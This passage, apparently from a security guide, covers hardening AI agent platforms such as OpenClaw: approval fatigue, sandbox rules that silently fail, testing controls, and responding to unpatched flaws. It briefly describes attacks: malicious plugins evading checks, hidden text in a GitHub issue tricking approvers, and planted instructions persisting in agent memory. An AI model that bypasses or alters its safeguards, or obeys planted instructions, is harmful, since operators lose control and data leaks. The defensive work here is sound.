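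One mistake in a shared check could also affect every tool. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the gateway's process, so a malicious plugin might avoid the check or alter it. The repeated omissions in OpenClaw are still a good reason for a shared check, as long as operators keep the controls outside the platform.

Pirch and colleagues argue that developers can improve security without new research or a new design by combining existing protections. Sandboxes and network filters are ready to use, and the four platforms the researchers tested already had different parts of the recommended protection. The researchers also call for separate contexts, clear trust boundaries, minimal permissions and tamper-resistant logs. A platform that adopts only some of these controls remains open to attacks the others would stop.

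### Approval fatigue and controls that fail unnoticed

Approval prompts work only if people read them. An assistant that asked for permission 60 times a day would send its operator 1,200 requests in a month of 20 working days. Nearly all would be harmless, and the operator might well start approving them by habit. Pirch and colleagues describe this approval fatigue as a known problem with phone permissions and say malicious skills could exploit it. They didn't measure it in agents, so it remains unclear how many prompts people can handle before they stop paying attention.

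The publisher of the manuals avoids most of the problem by reviewing each proposed change once, when the hosting site shows her exactly what would be published, instead of approving every file the assistant opens. Pirch and colleagues recommend permissions that are specific, easy to understand and linked to behaviour the user can observe. Even an attentive person can approve something harmful if the screen hides part of it, as the IBM Research testers showed with invisible text in a GitHub issue.

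IMDA recommends testing what happens when someone denies an approval request. If an operator asks the agent to clean up a folder, the agent should pause, show which files it plans to delete, and leave them alone if the operator says no.

Other controls can fail without anyone noticing. IMDA warns that a rule isolating a container from the network may have no effect because of how the container networking software is configured. An operator who read only the rule would think the agent was isolated. Similar small mistakes caused the two sandbox failures on IronClaw and NemoClaw in the four-platform test.

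The publisher can test these controls by attempting actions they should block. She can ask the assistant to visit a site that isn't on the allowlist, open its settings with write access, delete a log entry and publish a change. She should also attempt these actions directly from the assistant's account, because the model may refuse a request before it reaches the control. Updates can change permissions and network settings, so she should repeat the tests after each one.

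### What to do when a flaw has no patch

When someone announces a serious flaw, the operator may have to act before a fixed version exists. A sensible order is:

1. Remove exposure. Disconnect the gateway from outside networks and stop the agent from reading email, web pages and strangers' messages. Accepting only local connections may not be enough, as the Control UI attack showed.
2. Disable the affected tool. If the flaw is in the tool policy, turning the tool off there may have no effect. She can remove the plugin that supplies the tool, disconnect the node or shut down the machine.
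3. Update as soon as a fixed version is available, and leave the affected feature off until then.
4. Rotate secrets, which means replacing every password, key and token the agent could have reached, including the gateway token.
5. Inspect the stored approvals, settings and scheduled tasks for changes she didn't make.

She should wait until after the update to rotate secrets, because an attacker could use the same flaw to steal new ones issued before then. But if there are signs of theft, she should cancel the old secrets immediately, even if the assistant stops working, and issue replacements after the update. She also has to check that the old secrets no longer work, since OpenClaw has previously accepted old passwords after they were replaced.

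Inspection matters because a patch fixes the flaw but leaves an attacker's changes in place. For example, a program that an attacker added to a node's allowlist before the February fix would presumably have stayed there. Microsoft expects attackers to keep access through small changes like this more than through conventional malware. They might add a scheduled task, leave a tool permanently approved or give an outside application access to an online account. The operator should also check permitted senders, paired devices, installed skills and the agent's memory. Changes are easier to spot if she saved a copy of the settings when she first set up the machine.

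After an attack, rebuilding the machine is often more reliable than searching it for what the attacker left behind. Microsoft recommends preparing for a rebuild by backing up the agent's workspace, which doesn't include its credentials. A backup of OpenClaw's whole folder is easier to restore but also contains tokens, which may be the ones the attacker stole. Either backup can restore instructions the attacker planted if it was made after the attack began, so the operator should keep several older copies. The operator should also save the logs and a copy of the disk before erasing anything, or they may never learn what the attacker did.

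IMDA advises rebuilding from a clean image instead of just restarting, and checking any storage and online services the agent could change. *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, also covers emergency stops and restoring the last known safe state. These steps restore the systems but can't recall an email the agent has sent or data it has disclosed. The publisher would still have to tell her customers if an attacker had read their questions.

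An organisation may first have to find out where its agents are installed. Microsoft recommends listing every installation, the accounts each one uses and the inputs that can influence its tools. Without that list, a security team could patch the approved installation but miss an employee's forgotten copy that still runs the vulnerable version.
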